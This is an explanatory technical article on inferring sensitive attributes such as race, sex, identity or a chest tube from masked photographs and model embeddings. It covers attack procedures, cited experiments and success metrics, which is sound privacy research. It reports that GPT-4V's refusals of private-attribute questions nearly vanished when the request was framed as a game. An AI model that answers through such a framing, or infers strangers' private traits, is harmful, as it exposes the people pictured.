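# Inferring sensitive attributes from masked images and learned representations, and measuring how often it succeeds

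## What the attacker sees and wants to learn

Attribute inference is an attack on the privacy of data that someone has altered before sharing. The owner of a photograph may cover the face before sending the picture, or may send only a list of numbers computed from it. The recipient can still use the altered data for an agreed task, such as naming a hair colour or detecting a disease. An attacker uses the same data to recover a fact that the owner meant to hide, such as the person's identity, sex, race or past medical treatment. To do this, the attacker usually trains a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, on examples with known answers.

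Whether such attacks succeed matters in law as well as in engineering. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent European Data Protection Board guidelines with three criteria for judging whether data are anonymous: nobody can isolate one person's record, link records of the same person, or infer further facts about that person.

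An attacker might work at a company that predicts hair colour from customers' photographs. The customers do not want to be recognised, so they send either photographs with the face covered or only the numbers a model has computed from them. The company is supposed to predict only hair colour, but the attacker also wants to learn who the customers are.

### From photograph to representation

Call the original photograph x. A masked image, m(x), is a copy of x in which some pixels are missing, covered, blurred or replaced. *Privacy Blur* (2025) describes masking in two steps. A detector finds the private region, such as a face or a licence plate, and records it as a grid M, with a 1 for each pixel inside the region and a 0 for each pixel outside. A second operation then obscures the marked pixels. If it paints them all with one constant value c, the result is

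m(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ c,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVATEEDIT*, use this formula for photographs that people send to online editing services. Inside the face only c remains. Outside it, every pixel of x goes through unchanged, including the hair, and that is why the hair-colour company can do its work. The attacker gets those pixels too. As Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge, hair, clothing and body shape can still give away coarse attributes such as gender.

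The alternative to masking starts with an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers. This list is the image's representation, or embedding, written e. The five encoders that Bajar and colleagues examined produce between 384 and 2,048 numbers per scan. A person would learn nothing from looking at these numbers, but a classifier can find patterns in them. A complete hair-colour model consists of an encoder that computes e from x and a classifier that predicts hair colour from e.

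The task label, y, is what the recipient is allowed to predict, which here is hair colour. The sensitive attribute, s, is what the release should hide, which here is the customer's identity. Training data are the examples a model learns from, and test data are examples held back to check how well it does on new cases. Several models are involved here, each with its own training data. The encoder is often trained on millions of images from elsewhere. The company's hair-colour classifier has a second training set, and the attacker's classifier has a third, called auxiliary data.

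The representation e may contain information about identity even if the encoder was trained only to predict hair colour. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that a simple training objective doesn't prevent this. They trained a small network to classify the gender of faces in photographs of 500 people, and then trained a second classifier to identify the person in each photograph from the network's representations. The second classifier was right for 33.65% of the test photographs, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person. Nothing in the first network's training had rewarded it for telling individuals apart, and Song and Shmatikov called this effect overlearning.

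### Why anyone releases protected data

People send data that could reveal s partly because their own devices are too weak to run the whole model. Model partitioning, also known as split inference, divides the work between a device and a server. The customer's phone runs the first layers of the network on x to obtain e, then sends e to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns y. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) gives two advantages of this arrangement, that the phone computes only part of the model and that the server never receives x. These advantages conflict, because a weak device can run only a few layers. The part on the device is therefore usually shallow, as *InfoDecom* (2025) notes, and little processing separates e from the original image.

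Supporters of partitioning argue that a provider who holds only e has nothing left to misuse. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, describe such misuse in a service where a customer sends a face image to prove who she is. The provider infers her race from the image, which can lead to discrimination. Here identity is the permitted label y and race is the sensitive attribute s, though the same fact can be y in one service and s in another. The paper also covers joint training, where many people's devices send a shared model updates instead of raw data. It treats those updates as another kind of representation, since an observer can infer facts about the data from them.

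The same design has since spread to large language models, whose billions of parameters make them impractical to run entirely on a user's device. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) warns against assuming that these models' intermediate numbers protect privacy, because they may still encode the user's input.

Unlike partitioning, masking doesn't require access to the inside of the model, which commercial providers seldom grant. In Tamboli and colleagues' system, the phone covers the face, an online service turns the rest of the picture into, say, a professional portrait, and the phone puts the original face back into the result.

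Hospitals can run a large pretrained encoder once and share the embeddings with other centres, which then train small classifiers on them. This saves storage and transmission and spares the recipients most of the computing. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study such a case with chest X-rays. The task label is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals an invasive treatment when the hospital agreed to share only the diagnosis. Removing names and birth dates from the files does not guarantee anonymity, because the anatomy stays in the image. Brain shape alone can distinguish one person from another, according to earlier work that Bajar and colleagues review.

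Companies also release images to people who label them. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments* describes contractors in Nairobi who draw boxes around objects in images and video, some of it from Meta's camera glasses, to train AI systems. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 alleges that some of these workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's anonymisation. Meta disputes the allegations and says that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. Nobody has yet proved the claims in court. If they are true, the masking failed and workers could see sensitive attributes directly, without a classifier. Attribute inference is a risk even when masking works as designed.

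### Holder, recipient and attacker

He and colleagues divide the setting among three parties. They drew up the division for medical embeddings, but it fits masked photographs equally well.

| Party | What it has | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Data holder | The original images x, the encoder, and labels for both y and s | A release that is useful for predicting y and discloses little about s beyond what y already implies |
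| Honest recipient | m(x) or e, with y for the training examples | A good classifier for y |
| Attacker | m(x) or e, s for some cases, and y wherever the holder releases it | s for the remaining cases |

No one can ask the data holder to hide what y already implies. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the permitted diagnosis is a clue to whether the patient has a tube. Changing the embeddings can't remove that clue, because the recipient is entitled to the diagnosis.

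The same organisation can be both the honest recipient and the attacker. Security researchers call such a party honest-but-curious. The server in *InfoDecom*, for example, does not interfere with the normal running of the service but tries to infer private information from what it receives. A customer of the hair-colour company would get correct answers and see no sign that the company was also trying to infer private information. The attacker can also be an outsider, and Bajar and colleagues allow for one who obtains the embeddings through a data leak.

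To train a classifier for s, the attacker needs pairs of e and s, and the literature describes two ways of getting them. In the chest X-ray case, the attacker already knows s for part of the release. A hospital taking part in the exchange could look up which of its own patients had a chest tube and use those cases to learn about everyone else's patients. This attacker never has to run the encoder. Bajar and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows nothing about the released cases but has other brain scans, some with labels, and runs them through the same publicly available encoder. Song and Shmatikov make a similar assumption, and add that these auxiliary images need not come from the same dataset as the target. The first method requires less technical knowledge, while the second works even if the attacker has no connection with anyone in the release.

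The attacker does not have x. In the photo-editing system, the attacker also lacks the exact mask and the program that restores the face, but Tamboli and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the whole system works. This assumption is sensible for any protection sold to the public, because its workings are unlikely to stay secret.

The table leaves out the person in the picture, who also matters. With a phone app, that person may also be the data holder. But a hospital holds images of patients who may never hear of the release, and camera glasses record passers-by. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) recommend naming the system's user, the person the data describe and the adversary separately, because merging them can hide where trust breaks down.

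### Four attacks that are easily confused with this one

The names for attacks in this field overlap. Oksuz and colleagues treat attribute inference as a partial form of "model inversion", while other authors reserve that term for rebuilding images. The attacks differ in what the attacker starts with and what the attacker learns.

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone who has a copy of a woman's X-ray might query a hospital's model with it, notice that the model is unusually confident, and conclude that she was a patient in the hospital's study. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy in collaborative training, explain that the attack relies on differences in how a model behaves on data it has and has not trained on.

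Reconstruction recovers the image itself. In a partitioned hair-colour service, the server would use e to generate a picture that resembles the customer's photograph. *DRAG* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Attribute inference recovers only a single fact, so it can succeed where reconstruction produces only a blur. The defence *InfoDecom* counts the visual recognisability of x as the private information, and explicitly not any particular attribute, so a good result on that measure does not show whether e still reveals sex or race. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) also treats the leakage of meaning as a separate risk from the recovery of pixels.

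A third attack uses the model's output to fill in a missing value in a training record. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's age and diagnosis but not whether he smokes, and knows that his record was used to train a risk model. The attacker enters the record once with "smoker" and once with "non-smoker", and keeps the version that gives the more confident prediction. This attack is also called "attribute inference", but it works on tabular data. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* that it does not transfer to photographs, because an attacker would not have a photograph that is missing only the person's hair colour.

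Struppek and colleagues devised the fourth attack to get round that obstacle. Its target is a trained face recognition model in which each class, or output category, stands for one person, and its goal is a trait of that person, such as hair colour. The attacker has no picture of the person and no name. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker collects public photographs of unrelated people.
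2. An image generator edits each photograph into several versions that differ, as far as possible, only in hair colour. The attacker discards the edits that did not work.
3. The attacker submits the versions to the model and records the score that each receives for the chosen class.
4. Versions that share the person's real hair colour tend to score higher, so the scores point to the answer.

The attacker needs to see only the model's scores and can reuse the edited photographs against other models. In the experiments, the method also inferred gender and racial appearance accurately. Models hardened against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, leaked more than ordinary ones. The attack has a similar goal to the one on the hair-colour company, but it extracts a fact about someone whose photographs trained the model, without any data from that person.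 The attacker at the hair-colour company starts from a customer's own m(x) or e.

### People outside every training set

It follows that someone can fall victim to attribute inference without having contributed data to a model. The encoder has to be good at describing faces or scans in general, and the attacker's classifier has to have learned what s looks like in other people. Bajar and colleagues tested this on two collections of brain scans that had not been used to train any of their five encoders. Within each collection, they put all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set, so the attack classifier was tested only on people whose scans it had not been trained on. It still inferred their recorded sex with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for women and men) of up to 90.9% in one collection and 95.5% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

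An attacker can infer a person's group even when the encoder saw no examples of that group in training. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer race from the representations of faces of four races. The attack succeeded in 60.81% to 61.99% of cases, depending on which race the network had trained on, while always guessing the most common race gave 42.52%. Training on all four races raised the attack's accuracy only to 62.18%, so leaving a group out of the encoder's training data gave that group almost no protection.

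Identity is a partial exception, because to name a customer, the attacker needs a reference that links the name to that person, such as another photograph. The attacker still doesn't need the picture the customer sent, and the encoder doesn't need to have been trained on images of the customer.

This limits what some familiar safeguards, such as differential privacy, can do. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise during training to bound the influence of any one record on the finished model, and Capano and colleagues describe it as a defence against membership inference. It does not protect a customer whose photograph was never in the training data, because that photograph had no influence on the model. Her exposure begins when her phone sends m(x) or e, and only changing what the phone sends can reduce it.

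## How an attacker learns to read an attribute from a representation

Song and Shmatikov set out the procedure that later studies follow for inferring s from e. Write E for the encoder, so that e = E(x), and g for the attack classifier. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data, which are n images x₁, …, xₙ with known values s₁, …, sₙ of the sensitive attribute.
2. The attacker passes each image through the encoder to get the pairs (E(x₁), s₁), …, (E(xₙ), sₙ).
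3. The attacker trains g on these pairs, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss −(1/n) Σ log g(sᵢ | E(xᵢ)). Here g(s | e) is the probability that g gives to the value s when its input is e, so the loss is small when g gives high probability to the right answers.
4. The attacker observes a customer's representation e*, applies g to it, and takes the value with the highest probability as the guess.

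To infer its customers' race, the hair-colour company would need the encoder from its own app, an ordinary computer, and photographs of other people's faces labelled by race.

### What each step requires

The labels are usually the hardest part to get. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that to train the attack, an attacker with access to protected representations must also obtain sensitive labels for overlapping records and match them to the right representations. Matching is an obstacle for an attacker who learns from the release itself, like the hospital in the chest X-ray case, which has to know which embedding belongs to which patient. An attacker who can run the encoder avoids this problem by embedding images whose labels they already know.

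Studies differ on how much access to the encoder an attacker needs for the second step. Song and Shmatikov assume only black-box access, meaning the attacker can submit an image and get back its representation but can't see the model's parameters. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) assumes white-box access, or full access to the model, because the attack uses embeddings from inside the model. The difference hardly matters if the encoder is public or was supplied by the attacker's own company.

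Training g takes little compute. Song and Shmatikov used a network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and trained it for 50 passes through the auxiliary data. He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, tried attack classifiers with three to six layers, and three layers worked best in most cases.

A classifier can also be too simple to detect an attribute, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the attribute is absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested whether a patient's race can be inferred from chest X-ray embeddings produced by CLIP-type encoders, which learn by matching images to text. Plots of the embeddings showed no clear grouping by sensitive attribute. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training cases, did little better than chance for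 almost every encoder. A linear classifier failed for some encoders, but a small neural network still worked.

The number of labelled images the attacker needs depends on s. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, the auxiliary set was half the size of the encoder's training set. For the test with 500 people, that is about 30,000 photographs, or 60 of each person, which few attackers would have. Data for inferring race is easier to get, because the attacker can use labelled photographs of any strangers. He and Zhang repeated their attack with a tenth of the auxiliary data, or roughly 600 faces in their test on race. In most cases, this reduced attack on encoders trained without labels was still more accurate than the full attack on encoders trained with labels.

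An attacker who has the whole model can make better use of a small labelled set by continuing to train the model on it. Song and Shmatikov did this to infer identity, using sets between 2% and 10% of the size of the original training data. The resulting models beat networks trained from scratch on the same examples by 7 to 15 percentage points. This attack requires the image as input, so an attacker who sees only e can't use it.

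Inferring an attribute is harder when the attacker's auxiliary data come from a different source than the target data, and many experiments avoid this test. He and Zhang split each dataset into quarters, trained the encoder and the attack classifier on the same quarter, and tested the attack on another. The camera, cropping and labelling rules were therefore the same in training and testing. A real attacker's data might differ in these ways, which could lower the success rate.

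### The informed attacker

If the data holder protects the images before release, an informed attacker, who knows which protection the holder used, applies it to the auxiliary images before training. For masked photographs, the training pairs become (m(xᵢ), sᵢ), or (E(m(xᵢ)), sᵢ) if the holder sends representations of the masked photographs.

If the hair-colour company's customers cover their faces with a grey box, a classifier trained on uncovered faces may do no better than guessing, because it has learned to rely on the eyes, skin and mouth that the box hides. The informed attacker puts the same grey box on every auxiliary face and trains a new classifier, which can use only the hair, neck, clothes and background, and so learns whatever those reveal about s. If the first classifier fails, the cause is the mismatch between its training data and the customers' pictures, so its failure doesn't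 show that the masked pictures hide race.

The informed attacker only needs to run the masking software on other photographs, which is easy when the software is sold publicly. There is no need to undo the mask or recover any hidden pixels. If the software adds random noise, the attacker needs the same procedure for generating it, but not the particular noise added to the customer's picture.

The same reasoning applies to an encoder that its owner has trained to hide s. Song and Shmatikov trained their attack classifier on the output of such encoders. Its accuracy fell but usually stayed above the majority baseline.

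### Overlearning

Nobody trained the hair-colour encoder to represent race, so the third step depends on overlearning. Song and Shmatikov tested for it with small encoders. Those for faces took images of 50 × 50 pixels and ended in a layer of 64 numbers, which was all that the attack classifier received. These are their results for image encoders with no protection:

| What the encoder was trained to predict (y) | What the attacker inferred (s) | Attack success rate | Majority baseline |
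|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, on the UTKFace dataset | Race | 62.18% | 42.52% |
| Gender, on FaceScrub | Which of 500 people | 33.65% | 1.42% |
| Indoors or outdoors, on Places365 | Which of 365 types of scene | 31.03% | 1.37% |
| Identity, on PIPA | Whether two heads came from the same photograph | 87.95% | 68.50% |

The permitted label, gender, can't explain these figures. Gender and race are almost unrelated in UTKFace, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.035. In FaceScrub, identity determines gender, but an attacker who knew only the gender could do no better than always guess the most common person of that gender. That guess would be right at most 2.84% of the time, twice the majority baseline, so most of the 33.65% must come from other information in those 64 numbers.

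The encoders had probably learned general features of faces, which vary with race as well as with gender. Seeing several racial groups in training is unlikely to have taught the gender classifier to tell them apart, because the encoders trained on a single race revealed race almost as often as the one trained on all four groups.

Song and Shmatikov found some support for this when they compared a network trained to predict gender with one trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The networks' lower layers, which process the image first, learned very similar features early in training. On FaceScrub, even the higher layers were similar.

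Song and Shmatikov conjecture that the cause is the variety within each class of the training data. A class such as "woman" contains photographs of many individuals, and each individual's varied photographs form a cluster. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that large networks learn simple solutions when each class contains few clusters. Song and Shmatikov argue that a network needs more complex features when there are many clusters, and that these features are general enough to serve other tasks.

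To test the idea, they trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs, but of 500 people. The representations in the 50-person network stayed closer to their random starting point. This supports the conjecture only indirectly, because the comparison measured how far the representations had moved, not how well an attacker could read them.

### Which encoders reveal more

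Overlearning varies between encoders. He and Zhang also trained gender classifiers on UTKFace and tried to infer race, but they used a larger standard network, ResNet-18. Their attack was right in 42.2% of cases, barely better than the 42.1% achieved by always guessing the most common race. The two studies differ in network, image size, amount of training data and attack classifier, and it's unclear which of these explains the gap.

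He and Zhang got a very different result when they trained the same network by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The attack inferred race from the network's representations in 70.1% of cases. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image by cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it, then trains the encoder to give those two copies similar representations and copies of other images different ones. To tell thousands of faces apart, the encoder has to keep many of the details that distinguish them. The representations were still almost as good for the permitted task of predicting gender, with 85.8% accuracy compared with 87.5% for the supervised model trained on gender labels.

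Part of the difference between the contrastive and supervised encoders may come from extra data rather than the training method. The contrastive encoders were first trained on a separate set of 100,000 unlabelled images, whereas the supervised ones started from scratch. The result still matters in practice because organisations often share general-purpose encoders trained on large unlabelled collections.

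The network's design may matter too. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring areas, with transformers, which relate different parts of the image using a mechanism called attention. The researchers trained both kinds to classify gender in celebrity photographs and then inferred race. Among the smaller models, the attack was right in 68.5% of cases for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 73.1% for the transformer Swin-T. Among the larger models, it was right in 62.9% of cases for the convolutional network and 73.7% for the transformer.

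Attention cannot explain the whole difference, because the attack reached 72.0% on ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows other design choices from transformers. All of these numbers warrant caution, since the encoders classified gender correctly only about 65% of the time, which is poor for a two-way choice, and without a majority baseline it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy on race came from guessing the most common group. The macro F1 score, which gives each racial group equal weight, was only 0.38 for ResNet-50 but 0.55 for Swin-T, so the transformer's advantage doesn't seem to come from guessing alone.

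*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested four encoders that companies now use and that were not trained to recognise faces. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, CLIP learned from images with captions, and SSCD learned to detect copied pictures. The researchers, who work at the identity-verification company Persona, trained a linear classifier on 320 people to judge whether two embeddings showed the same person. They then tested it on 80 other people, with a threshold meant to accept only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table shows the share of pairs of the same person that the classifier accepted, with 16 training examples per person. It includes ArcFace, an encoder made for face recognition, for comparison.

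| Encoder | CelebA photographs | VGGFace2 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 14.1% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | 79.6% |

More examples per person made little difference for CLIP on the CelebA photographs, where a single example already gave 16.4%. George and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose encoders expose little about identity. This conclusion holds for a company that searches billions of images and can't tolerate false matches. An attacker with a short list of suspects could accept a much higher rate of false matches and so recognise more of the genuine pairs. The CelebA test also had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

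An encoder that reveals little about one attribute, such as identity, can still reveal others. *TrustCLIP* (2026) reports that a linear classifier sorted hair colour into four categories with 91.4% accuracy, using CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs. Bajar and colleagues found that their brain-scan encoders ranked differently when the task was inferring sex than when it was linking scans of the same person.

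### Attacks with few or no attribute labels

The four-step attack needs a new labelled dataset for each attribute. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* describes an attack called SLImE that needs no labels for s. The attacker uses their own encoder and public images with captions. They extract short tags from the captions, such as "man, rides, horse", and train a retriever, a model that ranks tags by how well they fit an embedding.

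The retriever understands only embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, so the attacker must translate the victim's. For this the attacker needs some images with embeddings from both encoders. Put the victim's embeddings of these images in the rows of a matrix E_V and the attacker's in the rows of E_A. The translation is the matrix W that minimises

‖E_A − E_V W‖²,

and a standard formula gives the solution without any training. The attacker multiplies a new victim embedding e by W and retrieves the tags that fit best. A language model then turns them into a caption.

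The experiments covered embeddings from Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP. Exact tags were hard to recover, with scores below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the retriever often found tags with a similar meaning. With 10,000 translation pairs, the captions scored close to 50 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when compared with captions that a language model had written from the correct tags. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

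With a single pair, the score was above 20, which the study presents as leakage from one leaked data point. The formula for W suggests that a generic caption would score about the same. With one pair, W turns every victim embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so the retriever gets practically the same input for every photograph and returns the same tags. Results with more pairs should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 20.

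SLImE also provides some evidence about auxiliary data from another source. When the test images showed kinds of objects missing from the attacker's captioned collection, the score for Gemini embeddings was 35.0, compared with 38.2 for more familiar images. Scores for the other three encoders dropped similarly, by three or four points. However, these tests measured the recovery of objects and scenes, not of a person's race, health or identity. An attacker who wants such an attribute has to infer it from the recovered tags, which may not reveal it.

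With a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, the attacker can skip the training stage. The attacker shows the model a photograph and asks about the person who posted it. This works on x or m(x) but not directly on e, because the model needs an image as input. SLImE gets around this by generating a rough image from the translated embedding. Vision-language models given only these images identified nearly half of the objects in the originals.

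In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested the direct approach on photographs from Reddit. Most showed rooms, desks and belongings but no people. The researchers labelled what they could infer from each picture, with the help of web searches, and dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. This left 554 labels for eight attributes. GPT-4V, the most accurate of the seven models, got 77.6% of them right. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). It was still 76.4% accurate on photographs showing no part of a person, where it used clues that masking a face would not remove.

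The model's safeguards did little to prevent this. GPT-4V refused 54.5% of the plain questions, but only 1.2% when the researchers presented the task as a game. The test took five minutes and cost $12, compared with about 40 hours and $1,400 for the human labelling.

The test included only photographs from which a human had managed to infer something, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often a model could infer a stranger's income from a random picture. The seven models ranked in nearly the same order on this test as on a general test of visual reasoning. The results for these older models therefore probably understate what current ones can do.

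Several photographs of a person reveal more than a single photograph does. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers for ten pictures each and for their actual attributes in 12 categories, from age and income to personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, uses a vision-language model to describe each picture and then compare pictures in groups of three. A language model combines the findings, asks follow-up questions about anything still missing, and infers each attribute. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both roles, HolmesEye scored 90.5 out of 100 on average. The same model scored 79.7 with a single prompt, and 50 human participants who could use search engines scored 75.5.

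These averages include partial credit, so they are not plain success rates. For numerical attributes such as income level, the score depended on how close the guess was. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded how similar the guess was to the truth, so it graded its own answers in the best-scoring setup. On sex, where a guess is either right or wrong, HolmesEye did only slightly better than the single prompt, scoring 91.4 compared with 90.7. The volunteers had also picked pictures that hinted at their attributes, which made the task easier than with an ordinary photo album.

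In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided collecting private facts by using 522 photographs from a public dataset and recording only whether a model answered a private question. Three older open models answered between 77% and 94% of the time, so they seldom refused. The true answers are unknown, so these results don't show how often the models were right.

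## Measuring how often the attack succeeds

The simplest measure of an attack is its success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of test cases in which the attack classifier g predicts s correctly. The success rate is misleading when one value of s is much more common than the others. Suppose a hospital releases embeddings of 1,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of the patients have a chest tube. A program that ignores the embeddings and always answers "no tube" is right for 900 patients, a success rate of 90%.

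### Accuracy, balanced accuracy, precision and AUROC

For a yes-or-no attribute, every test case has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a patient with a tube whom the attack flags, and a false negative (FN) is one whom it misses. A true negative (TN) is a patient without a tube whom the attack leaves alone, and a false positive (FP) is one whom it flags by mistake. Three measures follow from the counts:

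- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Balanced accuracy averages the attack's success rates on the two groups. An attack that always gives the same answer gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50%. If s has k possible values, balanced accuracy averages k success rates, and a constant answer scores 1/k. Precision is the share of patients flagged as having a tube who do have one.

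All three depend on a threshold, the score above which the attacker answers "tube". AUROC doesn't. Pick one patient with a tube and one without, at random, and call their embeddings e⁺ and e⁻. If g(e) is the score that the attack gives to "tube", then

AUROC = Pr[g(e⁺) > g(e⁻)] + ½ Pr[g(e⁺) = g(e⁻)].

A program that gives every patient the same score always produces a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The table shows these measures for the 1,000 patients, using invented figures. The last two rows show the same trained classifier at two thresholds. Its AUROC is calculated on the assumption that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

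| Attack | Tubes found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no tube" | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% | undefined | 0.50 |
| Flags 100 patients at random | 10 | 90 | 82.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Trained classifier, low threshold | 70 | 135 | 83.5% | 77.5% | 34.1% | 0.87 |
| Trained classifier, high threshold | 20 | 7 | 91.3% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 0.87 |

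No single measure covers both finding most of the tubes and producing a short list of patients to investigate. With the low threshold, the trained classifier finds most of the tubes but is less accurate than the program that learned nothing. With the high threshold, its balanced accuracy looks weak, but about three in four patients on an insurer's short list would be correctly flagged.

Precision also depends on how common the attribute is. Many studies test on equal numbers of people with and without the attribute, which makes accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. On a test set of 100 patients with the attribute and 100 without, the low-threshold classifier would flag 70 patients correctly and 15 by mistake, a precision of 82%, compared with 34% in the actual release.

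Thresholds also make success rates hard to compare. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) studied small changes to photographs that stop face recognition software from matching them to a person. When the software aligned and cropped the face first, as real systems do, the rate at which the protection succeeded fell by 2.7 percentage points for the weakest changes, 22.2 for medium ones and 5.2 for the strongest. However, the similarity scores shifted by about the same amount at all three strengths, between 0.028 and 0.037. A success rate moves little when nearly all cases are far from the threshold, so two masks can look equally good because the attack almost always fails, or almost always works, on both. Reporting the change in the attack's scores as well as its success rate would reveal the difference.

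None of these measures shows where the attacker's information came from, so Oksuz and colleagues call for comparing the attack with guesses based on how common each value is and on other known facts about the person. Identity has as many possible values as there are people, so it needs its own measures, such as how often the right person comes first in a ranked list.

### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

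A test measures one attack, but the data holder needs to know what the best attack could achieve. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, define both quantities. Let T be the attacker's training budget, counted in passes through the auxiliary data, and let ŝᵢ be the attack's guess for test case i after that much training. On a test set of n cases, with equal numbers for each value of s, the measured success rate is

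SR(T) = (1/n) × (number of cases with ŝᵢ = sᵢ).

The best possible rate, SR\*, belongs to an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each value of s given e. For each embedding it picks the most probable value, so it is right with probability maxₛ P(s | e). Averaging over all embeddings gives

SR\* = E[maxₛ P(s | e)].

Any other classifier also has to pick one value for each e, and no choice can be right more often than the most probable one. SR(T) therefore can't exceed SR\*, except by luck in the choice of test cases. A high measured rate shows that the embeddings reveal s, but a low one may mean either that they reveal little or that the attack was weak. Nobody can calculate SR\* for a real encoder, because the true probabilities are unknown.

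Wasif and colleagues' experiment shows that the attack's success depends on how long the attack classifier is trained. They trained a credit model in five ways, each meant to limit the influence of the applicant's age, and then tried to infer from its representations whether the applicant was over or under 25. The attack works the same way on their tabular data as on images. After the classifier had made 10 passes over its training data, the success rates were between 52.6% and 54.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. After 80 passes, the longest test, they were between 57.9% and 62.5%. All five were still rising, so more training would probably have increased them further.

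A short test can also hide differences between defences. The method that Wasif and colleagues proposed ranked third of the five after 10 passes, but was the best by about four points after 80.

The type of classifier can matter too. A small neural network inferred race from the chest X-ray embeddings when simpler classifiers failed. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests both a simpler classifier and a nonlinear network on language models' representations of clinical text, and warns that a simple classifier's accuracy gives no guarantee against stronger attackers. But *DeepObfuscator* (2019) reports that changing the attack classifier's architecture made no significant difference against its defence. A data holder can't tell in advance whether the choice of classifier will matter.

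Some attacks compare representations directly instead of training a classifier. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) targets face recognition systems that alter their representations to hide traits such as sex. The attacker runs a fairly small collection of labelled faces through the same protection, finds those most similar to the intercepted representation, and infers the trait from their labels. This works because protected representations must still group similar faces together to be useful for recognition. Earlier evaluations of these systems had generally not considered attacks designed for them. The same approach did poorly on the chest X-ray embeddings, so an attack that fails on one kind of representation may still be worth trying on another.

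The amount of auxiliary data also limits the attack. A classifier trained on 600 faces may miss patterns it would find with 6,000. A reported success rate means little without the classifier's type, its training budget and the number of labelled examples. If the rate levels off with stronger classifiers, more training and more labelled examples, a low result is more convincing, though it still doesn't prove that no better attack exists.

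### Measuring the attacker's uncertainty

Some studies measure how uncertain the attacker is instead of how often the attacker is right. If a classifier gives probability p to "yes" and 1 − p to "no", the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the classifier is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when p is one half.

*InfoScrub* (Wang, Orekondy and Fritz, 2021) presents a defence based on this measure. It first makes a version of a photograph with one attribute reversed, for example turning blond hair dark. It then blends this version with the original, pixel by pixel, to make a classifier as unsure as possible. In tests on ten facial attributes in CelebA photographs, the average entropy rose from 0.2 to 0.81 bits.

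A classifier can have high entropy and still favour one answer. One that is 75% sure has an entropy of 0.81 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues report average probabilities for eight of the attributes, and all eight stayed on the correct side of 50%. For photographs labelled male, the average probability of "male" fell from 98.1% to 62.0%. For the other photographs, it rose from 4.5% to 38.8%. Because entropy measures confidence and not correctness, an attacker who chose the more probable value might still have been right more often than not.

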